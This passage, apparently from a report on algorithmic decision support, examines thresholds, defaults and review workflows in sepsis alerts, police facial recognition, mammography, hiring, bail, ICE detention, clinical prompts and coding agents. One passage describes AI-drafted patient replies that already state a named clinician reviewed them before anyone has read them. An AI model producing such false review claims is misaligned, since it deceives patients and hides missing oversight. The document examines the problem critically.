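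Performance also varies between sites in ordinary times. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in one network. The first version's ranking probability ranged from 0.55, barely better than chance, to 0.73. The second version's range is much better, at 0.82 to 0.92, but the studies used different hospitals and methods, so the gap between versions is only approximate. The 2021 figures no longer fairly describe what Epic sells, but performance still varies between sites.

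### Kaiser Permanente starts from the staff

The Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, estimates each hour whether a patient on a general ward is likely to deteriorate within the next 12 hours. Its developers first decided how many alerts a ward could handle, about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, and then chose the threshold that produced that number. At this threshold, the model caught about half of the patients who went on to deteriorate, which would have seemed poor to a developer who looked only at sensitivity.

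The alerts went to a team of specially trained nurses working remotely, not to ward staff. These nurses reviewed the patient's record and contacted the hospital's rapid-response nurse if the alert looked real. They acted as a second threshold that could use information the model lacked, and they spared the ward most of the false alarms.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the programme as Kaiser introduced it at 19 hospitals one after another. The study compared patients who crossed the threshold after the launch with earlier patients who would have triggered an alert had the programme been running. The risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

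This is among the more encouraging results for any hospital alert, but Kaiser did not randomise the hospitals, and other care may have improved over the same period. Kaiser also introduced the model, the threshold, the remote nurses and the rapid-response protocol together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the benefit. Escobar and colleagues did not test sending the model's alerts straight to the ward, which a hospital might be tempted to do to save the remote nurses' salaries.

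### The match threshold for the UK police database

In these hospitals, both errors mostly affect the patients being scored, whereas a false match in a police face search affects someone other than the person in the uploaded image. An officer uploads a still image of an unknown suspect, and software from Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns candidates whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. If the database has no photograph of the suspect, every candidate is a false match.

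The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software at several thresholds, using images of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs. The second column below shows the equivalent of sensitivity. The remaining columns show the share of searches that returned a match even though the person searched for was not in the database.

| Threshold | Finds a person who is in the database | False match, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
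|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Asian people produced a false match 4.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for white people. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but a racial gap appeared in correct matches. The software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. With this algorithm, raising the threshold protects people in the database from false suspicion but misses more suspects, at rates that differ by race.

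These rates won't carry over exactly to real searches. The volunteers' images were mostly sharp and well lit, unlike much CCTV footage. The real database is about a hundred times larger, so a search has many more chances to return a stranger who looks similar. The laboratory also tested the algorithm without the officers who check its candidates.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a December 2025 investigation by Wilding and Boffey based on internal documents, reported that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold in response. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed its decision after forces complained that they were getting too few investigative leads. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal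 to the month after the order, but according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, an account of a later official inspection, the council announced and reversed the change within November 2024.

Did the police lose good leads or bad ones? A search can return a candidate because the suspect is in the database and the software finds them, or because the suspect is absent and it finds someone else. If q is the share of searches in which the suspect is in the database, then, roughly,

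share of searches with a match = q × (rate of finding the suspect) + (1 − q) × (false-match rate).

On the laboratory's images, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would lower the rate of correct matches by about 8 percentage points and the rate of false matches by nearly 33, so most of the lost leads would have been wrong. On blurred footage, though, genuine matches also get low scores, and a high threshold may discard many of them. The inspectors found that both false and successful matches fell, according to Biometric Update. The figures of 56% and 14% don't separate the two, so they don't show whether the higher threshold made the tool less useful or only made it return fewer names.

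The council made both decisions without the data protection regulator, which might have asked for that breakdown. In ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in force, but Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that at the operational setting the software returns a match in over 99% of searches where the suspect is in the database. If that figure comes from the laboratory's images, the threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the false-match rate for Black women starts at 10% and rises steeply as the threshold falls.

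Police are more open about the thresholds for live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. South Wales Police allows a lower setting only with a full written rationale. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so a threshold of 0.64 is not necessarily laxer than the 0.80 used elsewhere. POST, which briefs the UK Parliament on science, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct.

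The argument for a low threshold on the national database is that people check the results. The Home Office stresses that a trained operator and then an investigator must look at every candidate, and that officers must find other evidence before they act. The argument is reasonable if the checks work, because a false match would then take up only a few minutes of an officer's time, while a missed match may leave a violent offender at large.

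The inspection suggests that they do not always work. The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported in 2026 that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. It also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action" (quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*). A match does not count as evidence of identity, but in a Home Office survey of 779 database users, which Biometric Update also describes, roughly a third were wrong or unsure about this.

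Nobody has shown that the bias led to a wrongful arrest. The council's documents recorded no reports of one from any force by November 2025, and the inspectors could not establish whether one had happened. This is limited reassurance, because forces that keep poor records of their searches would struggle to trace an arrest back to a search.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in laboratory tests it found every person in the database and made no false matches for any group across a range of thresholds. If results on real footage are similar, police will no longer have to choose between leads and fairness when they set a threshold. But after the inspection, Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against this kind of surveillance, said police were still using the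 old algorithm at biased settings. The inspectors gave the Home Office until December 2027 to set up the new national system.

### Routing mammograms to one reader or two

The police threshold determines whom officers look at. In breast screening, routing rules can also determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every one, although the great majority of women screened do not have cancer. Two large studies used AI to allocate these readings, each under different rules.

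In MASAI, a Swedish trial, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The radiologists saw the score and, for higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading without AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False-positive rates were almost equal, at 1.5% and 1.4%. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248, compared with 109,692 in the control group).

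Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, so finding more cancers is not automatically good. A more telling measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Counting these as misses gives a sensitivity of 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%, in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both.

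The trial was designed to test whether the rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher with AI-supported screening than with ordinary screening, and the result met that criterion (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The confidence interval is too wide to establish that the AI prevented any interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra detections may be cancers that ordinary screening would have found two years later, and some may be overdiagnosis. The next screening round should help to distinguish between them.

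In PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, two radiologists still read every woman's mammograms. The software labelled mammograms that looked clearly normal so that radiologists could move through them faster. It also had what the researchers called a safety net. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The safety net redirected the attention of a radiologist who was already reading the case, and only after that radiologist had made an initial judgment.

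*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. With AI, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% after adjustment for differences between the groups. They also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when using AI. But PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and the adjustment may not have accounted for everything that influenced that choice. The 2025 results also did not include data on interval cancers, so PRAIM provides weaker evidence than MASAI on what screening missed.

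In PRAIM, the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. These recalls give some idea of what would happen if nobody read the mammograms labelled normal. A programme that let the software clear them without a radiologist would have missed the cancers in these 20 women, spared nearly 1,900 others a needless recall, and saved more than half of the reading. Whether to accept that exchange is a judgment about harms, like the choice of M and F for sepsis.

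Buying the software does not guarantee that a health service will get the MASAI result. In both studies, the AI changed the radiologists' attention as well as the routing of cases, so nobody knows how much each change contributed. The effect of cutting a reader also depends on what managers do with the time saved. If they raise each radiologist's daily quota, the single reader in a MASAI-style programme may be more hurried than the readers in the trial.

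### A ranking cut-off in hiring

In MASAI, one radiologist read even the lowest-scoring mammogram, but a recruiter may never read an application near the bottom of a ranked list. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications, a tool ranks them, and the recruiter opens the first 40. The employer might have told the tool to reject the other 360, or it might have set no cut-off but given the recruiter only one afternoon. Either way, the 360 applications go unread, although in the second case the vendor can truthfully say that its software rejects no one.

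A cut-off by rank, unlike a cut-off by score, depends on who else applies. A recruiter reads the application that comes 31st out of 400. If the employer advertises more widely and attracts 1,200 similar applicants, the same application with the same score would come about 93rd and go unread. Staff capacity sets the threshold, as it did at Kaiser. But nurses on the ward could still notice if a Kaiser patient below the threshold got worse, and an unread applicant has no similar safeguard.

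Where the cut-off is set also affects how unequal the outcome is. In a hypothetical pool of two equally large groups, scores follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. If the recruiter reads the top half of all applicants, the lower-scoring group gets through at 82% of the other group's rate. If the recruiter reads only the top tenth, that falls to 64%. An old US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination, so the same tool would pass at one cut-off and fail at the other. An audit of the model that ignores the cut-off could miss this difference.

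*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes how a municipality that was considering a commercial AI recruitment tool filled its senior posts without one. A recruiter and a hiring manager each scored every CV on a four-grade scale and then met to agree a shortlist, so at least two people looked at each applicant before anyone was eliminated. Personality tests, interviews and reference checks followed. An AI recruitment tool might displace the initial review by two people.

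The two assessors did not have to document their scores in any structured way, and nobody formally recorded why an applicant missed the shortlist. Brännström and colleagues list questions that each party may legitimately ask, and the first one for a candidate is "Was I hired, and at what step was I eliminated?" They argue that an organisation can answer such a question only if its process preserves the necessary information. With a ranking tool, that would mean keeping each applicant's rank, the cut-off used that day, and a record of which applications someone opened. An employer that kept only the final list could explain how the model weighs experience but could not tell an applicant whether a person had read their application.

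In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from Workday, which sells recruitment software, led to his rejection from more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed the age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. The ruling was procedural and did not find that the tools discriminate.

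An employer may find it hard to discover its mistakes here. If the recruiter likes most of the 40 applications she reads, she learns that the tool's positive predictive value is high. But she can't judge its sensitivity, because that depends on how many good applicants were among the 360 she never saw. To check, the employer can mix a random sample of applications from below the line into the recruiter's pile, hide the ranks, and see how many of the sampled applicants she would invite.

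## Choosing what happens by default: a score, a recommendation or a prepared action

The organisation decides in advance how much of the work the system does before a case reaches a reviewer. For the woman with pneumonia, the screen could show only her risk score, add a recommendation to draw blood cultures, or open a completed order form that the physician only has to sign. Under auto-accept, the system would place the order itself unless someone cancelled it. Her score is the same each time, but each step makes it easier to agree with the system and harder to disagree.

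Organisations often introduce a model and its recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changed people's decisions. Kentucky's bail courts are a rare exception, because judges there already had risk assessments when the state began recommending how to act on them.

### Bail in Kentucky before and after June 2011

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to isolate the effect of a recommendation. After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant and phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer scored each defendant using a 12-question checklist that included past convictions and missed court dates. A total of 0 to 5 points meant a low risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, 6 to 13 a moderate one,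 and 14 to 24 a high one. Judges heard the risk level but not the points.

On 8 June 2011, a state law added a recommendation of release without money bail (Albright's "lenient bail") for the low and moderate risk levels, without changing the checklist. High-risk cases got no recommendation. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

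The legislature recommended lenient bail for many more cases than judges had been granting it. The recommendation applied to scores below 14, which covered the roughly 90% of cases rated low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had set lenient bail in only 32%. The legislature could have used the same risk scores to match what judges were already doing by limiting the recommendation to scores below 4.

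Albright estimated the effect in two ways. The first, differences-in-differences, compares how two groups changed over time. Low- and moderate-risk defendants got the new recommendation and high-risk defendants did not, so anything else that affected all of Kentucky's courts that summer should appear in both groups. In about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk defendants (16 to 17 points in the paper's appendix). The starting rate was 31%, so lenient decisions rose by about half. Albright left out offences for which the same law had police issue citations instead of making arrests, because losing those cases partway through would have changed the mix of defendants. The main weakness is that the data begin when Kentucky last revised the checklist, less than three months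 before the law, which leaves little time to check that the two groups had been moving in parallel.

The second method, differences-in-discontinuities, compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Scores of 13 and 14 represent almost the same risk, but after the law only the score of 13 came with a recommendation. Judges were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to set lenient bail just below the cut-off than just above it. A gap of 6.5 points already existed before the law, because judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and because defendants just above the cut-off more often had felony convictions. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who received lenient bail.

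Before the law, the officer and the judge could leave the risk level out of their call, but afterwards they had to discuss it. Some of the apparent effect in both estimates might therefore come from judges who had previously ignored the levels. To estimate how often that happened, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same.

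| Gap in lenient bail at the cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (only moderate gets the new recommendation) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (both get the new recommendation) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

If judges had always used the levels, the gap in the second row would have been the same in both periods. It was 80% as large before the law (7.9/9.9), so Albright infers that judges used the levels in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the estimate of 6.2 points also includes the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". If L is the size of that effect,

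effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L.

L is at least zero, assuming a "high" label never makes judges more lenient. It is at most 8.1 points, because 80% of it cannot exceed the 6.5-point gap from before the law. The recommendation alone therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

That range allows for not knowing L, but it treats 6.2 and 80% as exact, and both are based on the few weeks before the law. In undated slides on the same project, Albright gave 7.6 points instead of 6.2. A separate check that doesn't depend on L uses defendants with a score of zero and a misdemeanour charge. They were so obviously low-risk that a judge could hardly have learned anything from the label, yet lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 points for them too, from 66%.

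Even in the weakest setting, where the reviewer sees a risk level and no advice, an organisation influences decisions by choosing the cutoffs between levels. The second row of the table gives an example. Defendants with nearly identical scores were labelled either "low" or "moderate", and the label changed the rate of lenient bail by 8 to 10 points.

### Better information or less blame

Why would judges decide differently when their information about risk was the same? Albright compares two theories. In the first, a recommendation matters only because it tells the judge something about the risk. Judges who already knew the level would learn nothing new, so their decisions should not change. In the second, a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge personally. A judge sets money bail when

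chance of misconduct after lenient bail × blame for it > chance that money bail leads to detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone.

If a defendant commits a crime after lenient bail, the public can blame the judge. If the judge was following the legislature's recommendation, the legislature takes some of that blame. The judge then risks less blame by being lenient, and so has reason to set money bail in fewer cases.

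The results count heavily against the first theory, since lenient bail rose at every score from 0 to 13. The evidence that fear of blame explains the results is weaker. Albright cites court observers in New York City who heard judges say that they released people only because the law forced them to. But she had no measure of blame in Kentucky and says only that her results are consistent with this explanation. Judges may also have deferred to the legislature, preferred not to give a reason for disagreeing, or taken the recommendation for normal practice, as people often do with defaults. Comparing judges who face a contested election with judges who don't could help tell these explanations apart, because the first group has more to fear from blame.

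The study also measured judges' decisions but not what the defendants did next, so it cannot show whether the additional lenient decisions were good ones.

The recommendation did not help all defendants equally. The results by race are in the slides but not in the April 2025 paper. Albright calculates that if judges had followed the checklist mechanically, 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants would have received lenient bail, a gap of 3.3 points. The actual figures after the law were 36.7% and 46%, a gap of 9.3 points. Judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

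Some of this came from differences between judges. Judges whose caseloads had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded to the recommendation by 3.8 points less, about a quarter of the average effect. Albright found that the judges' own race, their experience, how competitive their elections were, and local crime rates did not explain the pattern. She suggests that a recommendation may protect judges from blame less in some counties than in others, though this is speculative. An audit of the checklist would have found a gap about a third as large as the one defendants experienced.

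### Removing a recommendation at ICE

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change. Its officers use a risk tool to help decide whether to detain a noncitizen, and their supervisors can overrule them. The tool stopped recommending bond in about February 2015, according to an analyst's court declaration published by the civil-liberties group NYCLU (2020). On 5 June 2017 ICE also stopped it from recommending release. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security said it was bringing the tool into line with President Trump's executive order on border security.

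*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases and referred the rest to a supervisor. Releases fell from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions. Officers departed from the tool's detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

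Hausman reports that before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. They treated advice to release as permission, which they often declined to use, and advice to detain as close to an order. Once the tool stopped recommending release, little else led officers to release anyone. Hausman knows of no criminal court in which judges have followed detention advice so closely, and suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain this.

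The drop in releases looks like the reverse of the Kentucky result, but Hausman cannot say how much of it came from the missing recommendation. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, so officers saw different information about risk as well as different advice. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds, which narrowed another route to release. In Kentucky the checklist stayed fixed while the recommendation changed, so Albright's estimate better isolates the recommendation's effect.

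Whatever the split, ICE changed the outcome for about one person in twenty by editing its software. Mulligan and Bamberger's argument about procurement also applies here, because the agency made policy by configuring software. Hausman concludes that agencies should announce such changes as they would any other policy change.

### Advice that makes mistakes more expensive

The example of ICE's supervisors shows that a reviewer can face consequences for disagreeing even if it takes only a click. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A reviewer chooses between a safe action, such as detention, and a risky one, such as release. She has the tool's recommendation and some information the tool lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. She and the organisation agree about the harm of each mistake,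 but she faces an extra personal penalty if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The penalty might be an audit, bad publicity or just more regret.

Suppose a needless detention does 1 unit of harm and a release that ends badly does 4. The best rule is to release anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the tool recommends detention, and the judge would suffer a further 5 units if she released the defendant and it went badly. Her cut-off falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. If she estimates the risk at 15% based on everything she knows, including the recommendation, she detains a defendant the organisation would want released. What she learned in court, which was the reason for having a judge, doesn't change the outcome.

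McLaughlin and Spiess propose that if reviewers are afraid to override one kind of advice, the tool should give that advice less often. It should also be able to give no recommendation when it is unsure, so that the reviewer can use her own information without a penalty. Where reviewers treat a high score as advice, the designer may need to withhold the score too. Withholding it discards information, so in the model it is worth doing only if the distortion it removes does more harm than the loss of information. The model alone is not enough to determine this, because the size of the penalty for overriding advice varies between workplaces.

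The model fits ICE better than Kentucky. In it, reviewers face a penalty for mistakes they make by going against advice, but when a judge sets money bail against lenient advice, a mistake is rarely discovered because needless detentions stay hidden. Albright's version, in which following the advice reduces the blame for a release that goes wrong, explains Kentucky more naturally. It also suggests that stronger advice can improve decisions if reviewers were already too cautious.

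### Prepared orders and prompts in hospitals

A prepared action goes further than a recommendation because the reviewer has to undo something to disagree. Suppose the order form for an opioid painkiller opens with 30 tablets filled in. A surgeon who would have typed 12 has to notice the number and change it. If the hospital lowers the preset to 10, a surgeon whose patient needs 20 has to do the same. When surgeons leave the preset unchanged, 30 can put spare tablets in people's homes, and 10 can leave some patients in pain until they reach a doctor. An empty field would avoid both problems, but each order would take a few seconds longer and surgeons might make typing mistakes. The hospital can check its own records for the preset's influence. If prescriptions cluster at exactly 30 and the cluster moves to 10 after the change, the preset was determining the quantity for many patients.

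A prompt is milder because it reminds the clinician to act but leaves the action to them. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested prompts in nine cancer clinics with 20,506 patients. A serious-illness conversation covers what a patient understands about the illness and what matters most to them, and most patients die without one. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months and flagged anyone whose risk was 10% or more. Each week, clinicians received a list of flagged patients with upcoming visits and an email comparing their rate of conversations with their colleagues'. They also received a text message on the morning of a flagged patient's visit unless they had opted out. The clinics introduced the prompts at different times, in random order.

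Among flagged patients, the share of visits with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The odds of a recorded conversation were about 4.5 times as high as before, but 2.6 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.7) after adjustment for the group of clinics and the calendar period, so part of the raw rise probably came from other differences between the two periods. Conversations also increased for patients the model had not flagged, from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits. No text message concerned those patients, so the emails or a change of habit must have had some effect.

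The trial made the reminder the default, but clinicians still held no conversation at more than 86% of flagged visits. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or similar treatment in their last two weeks was 10.4% in the control period and 7.5% with the prompts. Hospice enrolment, intensive care and deaths in hospital did not differ. The threshold for flagging also mattered, because a clinic that relied only on the flags would have overlooked many patients who died. By the end of the study, 35% of flagged patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the others, but the unflagged group was so much larger that it accounted for 44% of all deaths.

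The results of a later trial, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, were less impressive. Among 4,450 high-risk patients, prompts to both clinicians and patients brought a marginal improvement over an active control, which was another intervention rather than ordinary care alone. More broadly, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*. They found consistent benefits for systems that read images and signals, but mixed results in the 15 trials of prediction and decision support. They attribute the mixed results to how well each system fitted into the clinic's work, but they did not pool the trials, so this is their interpretation and not a measured effect.

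### Drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals now use language models to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors. A draft makes one answer the easiest to send. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025, most of them using simulated messages. In live pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

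*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a live study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies in primary care. Physicians with access to GPT-4 drafts spent more time reading, saved no time replying, and sent longer messages. In the examples given, they kept the drafts' pleasantries and made substantive changes to the rest.

That is a much weaker pull than the ICE officers felt, partly because a doctor can discard a draft without explaining herself to a supervisor and often knows the patient. But frequent editing does not show that doctors catch errors. A doctor may shorten a draft and make it sound more like herself but leave a wrong dose untouched. To find out how many errors doctors miss, a hospital would have to plant known errors in drafts, as Draft One can do for police, and count how many remain when doctors press send. It would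 need to do this in a simulation so that no patient receives the errors. It would also need to know how often doctors make comparable errors when they write from scratch. If 3% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch 70% of these, nine in every 1,000 messages go out with a serious error, which is an improvement only if unaided doctors would send more than nine.

An AI-generated draft can also include a statement that it has been reviewed, even though nobody has read it yet. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft that the physician replaced with a 59-word reply. The software had already ended the draft with a statement that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named person. A clinician who sends such a draft unread falsely assures the patient that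 she reviewed it, so the hospital should add the statement only after she edits the draft or explicitly confirms that she has reviewed it.

### Coding agents and approval in advance

Under the strongest default, the system acts unless the person stops it. RealPage built an auto-accept setting into its rent-setting software, but the best recent figures on how people use such a setting come from programmers using Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action by default, but users can turn on auto-approve to let it continue by itself.

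The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in Anthropic's study of its own users, new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions. The share grew as users gained experience. Anthropic interprets the increase as growing trust, but notes that some users may just be adjusting the product to a preference for more independence, according to the study text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The experienced group may also contain more people who were comfortable with auto-approve from the start, because people who dislike working with an agent tend to stop using it.

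Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to monitoring, which is the move from management by consent to management by exception that the airline pilots preferred when they were busy. This may be sensible, because a person who clicks "approve" every few seconds can stop reading what she approves, while someone who watches the whole task may notice when it goes off course.

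The figures can't show whether it was sensible, because they count permissions, not mistakes. A user who approved every action by hand may have checked them no more carefully than one who used auto-approve. Anthropic argues that users give its models less freedom than the models could handle, and cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, which is acceptable when a programmer will check the finished work and unacceptable when the agent is allowed to change a live payment system.

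### When a strong default helps, and for whom

A prepared action is right in some share of cases, a. The reviewer leaves a share k of the right ones alone and corrects a share c of the wrong ones. The share of decisions that end up right is

a × k + (1 − a) × c.

The default helps if reviewers get more cases right with it than they would from an empty form. In an invented example, a hospital fills in a standard drug dose. Staff leave 99% of the right doses alone but correct only 30% of the wrong ones. One patient in twenty has kidney disease and often needs a lower dose.

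| | Other patients (95%) | Kidney disease (5%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared dose is right | 96% | 60% | 94% |
| Final dose is right, starting from an empty form | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Final dose is right, starting from the prepared dose | 96% | 71% | 95% |

The hospital's overall share of correct doses rises from 92% to 95%, but the share for patients with kidney disease falls from 88% to 71%. To get back to the 88% achieved with an empty form, staff would have to correct about 72% of these patients' wrong doses instead of 30%. Asking staff to be more careful is unlikely to achieve that. The hospital could instead leave the dose empty for anyone with poor kidney function, much as McLaughlin and Spiess's tool makes no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.

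Errors from a default also tend to be alike. Doctors who start from an empty form set some doses too high and others too low, and a pharmacist may notice an unusual one. If a preset dose is too high, every patient of the same kind gets the same overdose, which can look like normal practice after a few months. But once someone finds the fault, the hospital can correct it everywhere with one change, which it couldn't do with each doctor's separate habits. How long the error lasts depends on whether anyone compares outcomes for the patients the default fits worst.

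The harm from a wrong default also depends on the action that follows. A needless text message about a serious-illness conversation takes up a few seconds of an oncologist's time. An agent's bad edit to a file does little harm if the programmer keeps earlier versions. But a wrongly detained person loses days or months that nobody can give back, so the case for requiring a person's active decision is much stronger there, even if the tool is usually right. ICE had kept that requirement on paper, and its officers still made every decision. But the tool no longer recommended release, and supervisors more often overruled officers who chose it anyway.

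## Deciding when the reviewer sees the AI's advice

A rule that a person must make every decision doesn't specify when that person sees the AI's recommendation. Suppose a radiologist has to decide whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and the hospital's software looks for one too. The hospital can show her the software's answer at any of five points.

- **At once, beside the X-ray (a one-step workflow).** This is quick, and the software can draw her attention to something she would have missed. But people tend to stay too close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.
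- **After she records her own judgment (a two-step workflow).** Her judgment is then independent of the software, and the hospital can see what the advice changed. The extra step may take time, and she may not want to give up her first answer.
- **On request.** The software interrupts her only when she wants help, but if she is confident and wrong, she has no reason to ask.
- **After a delay.** She has time to think, though she might just wait for the answer.
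- **Only if she and the software disagree.** She doesn't have to read advice that would change nothing, as with the safety net in German breast screening. But if both make the same mistake, nobody looks again.

### X-rays of dogs, read in one step or two

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the one-step and two-step workflows among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Software scored every finding and put a red flag on those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing them and could then revise those answers.

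The one-step group reported 71% of the flagged findings and the two-step group 65%. A comparison around the threshold, like Albright's around the bail cut-off in Kentucky, shows the anchoring more clearly. The one-step group reported 20% of findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, while the two-step group reported 25% and 40%. The difference between the groups came mostly from findings that didn't need urgent care. For flagged critical findings, the rates were almost equal (67% and 65%).

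Radiologists in the one-step group followed the software more closely whether it was right or wrong. For the findings that experts usually agree about, they were correct 96% of the time when the software was right and 62% when it was wrong. The two-step group was correct 94% and 66% of the time. If a is the share of findings the software gets right, the one-step workflow produces more correct answers when

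96a + 62(1 − a) > 94a + 66(1 − a), or equivalently a > 2/3.

This break-even point is very rough because it is based on so few radiologists. But it shows how a workflow that makes people worse at catching errors can still improve average accuracy if the model is usually right. It also suggests that the best order may differ for a group of patients on whom the model does badly.
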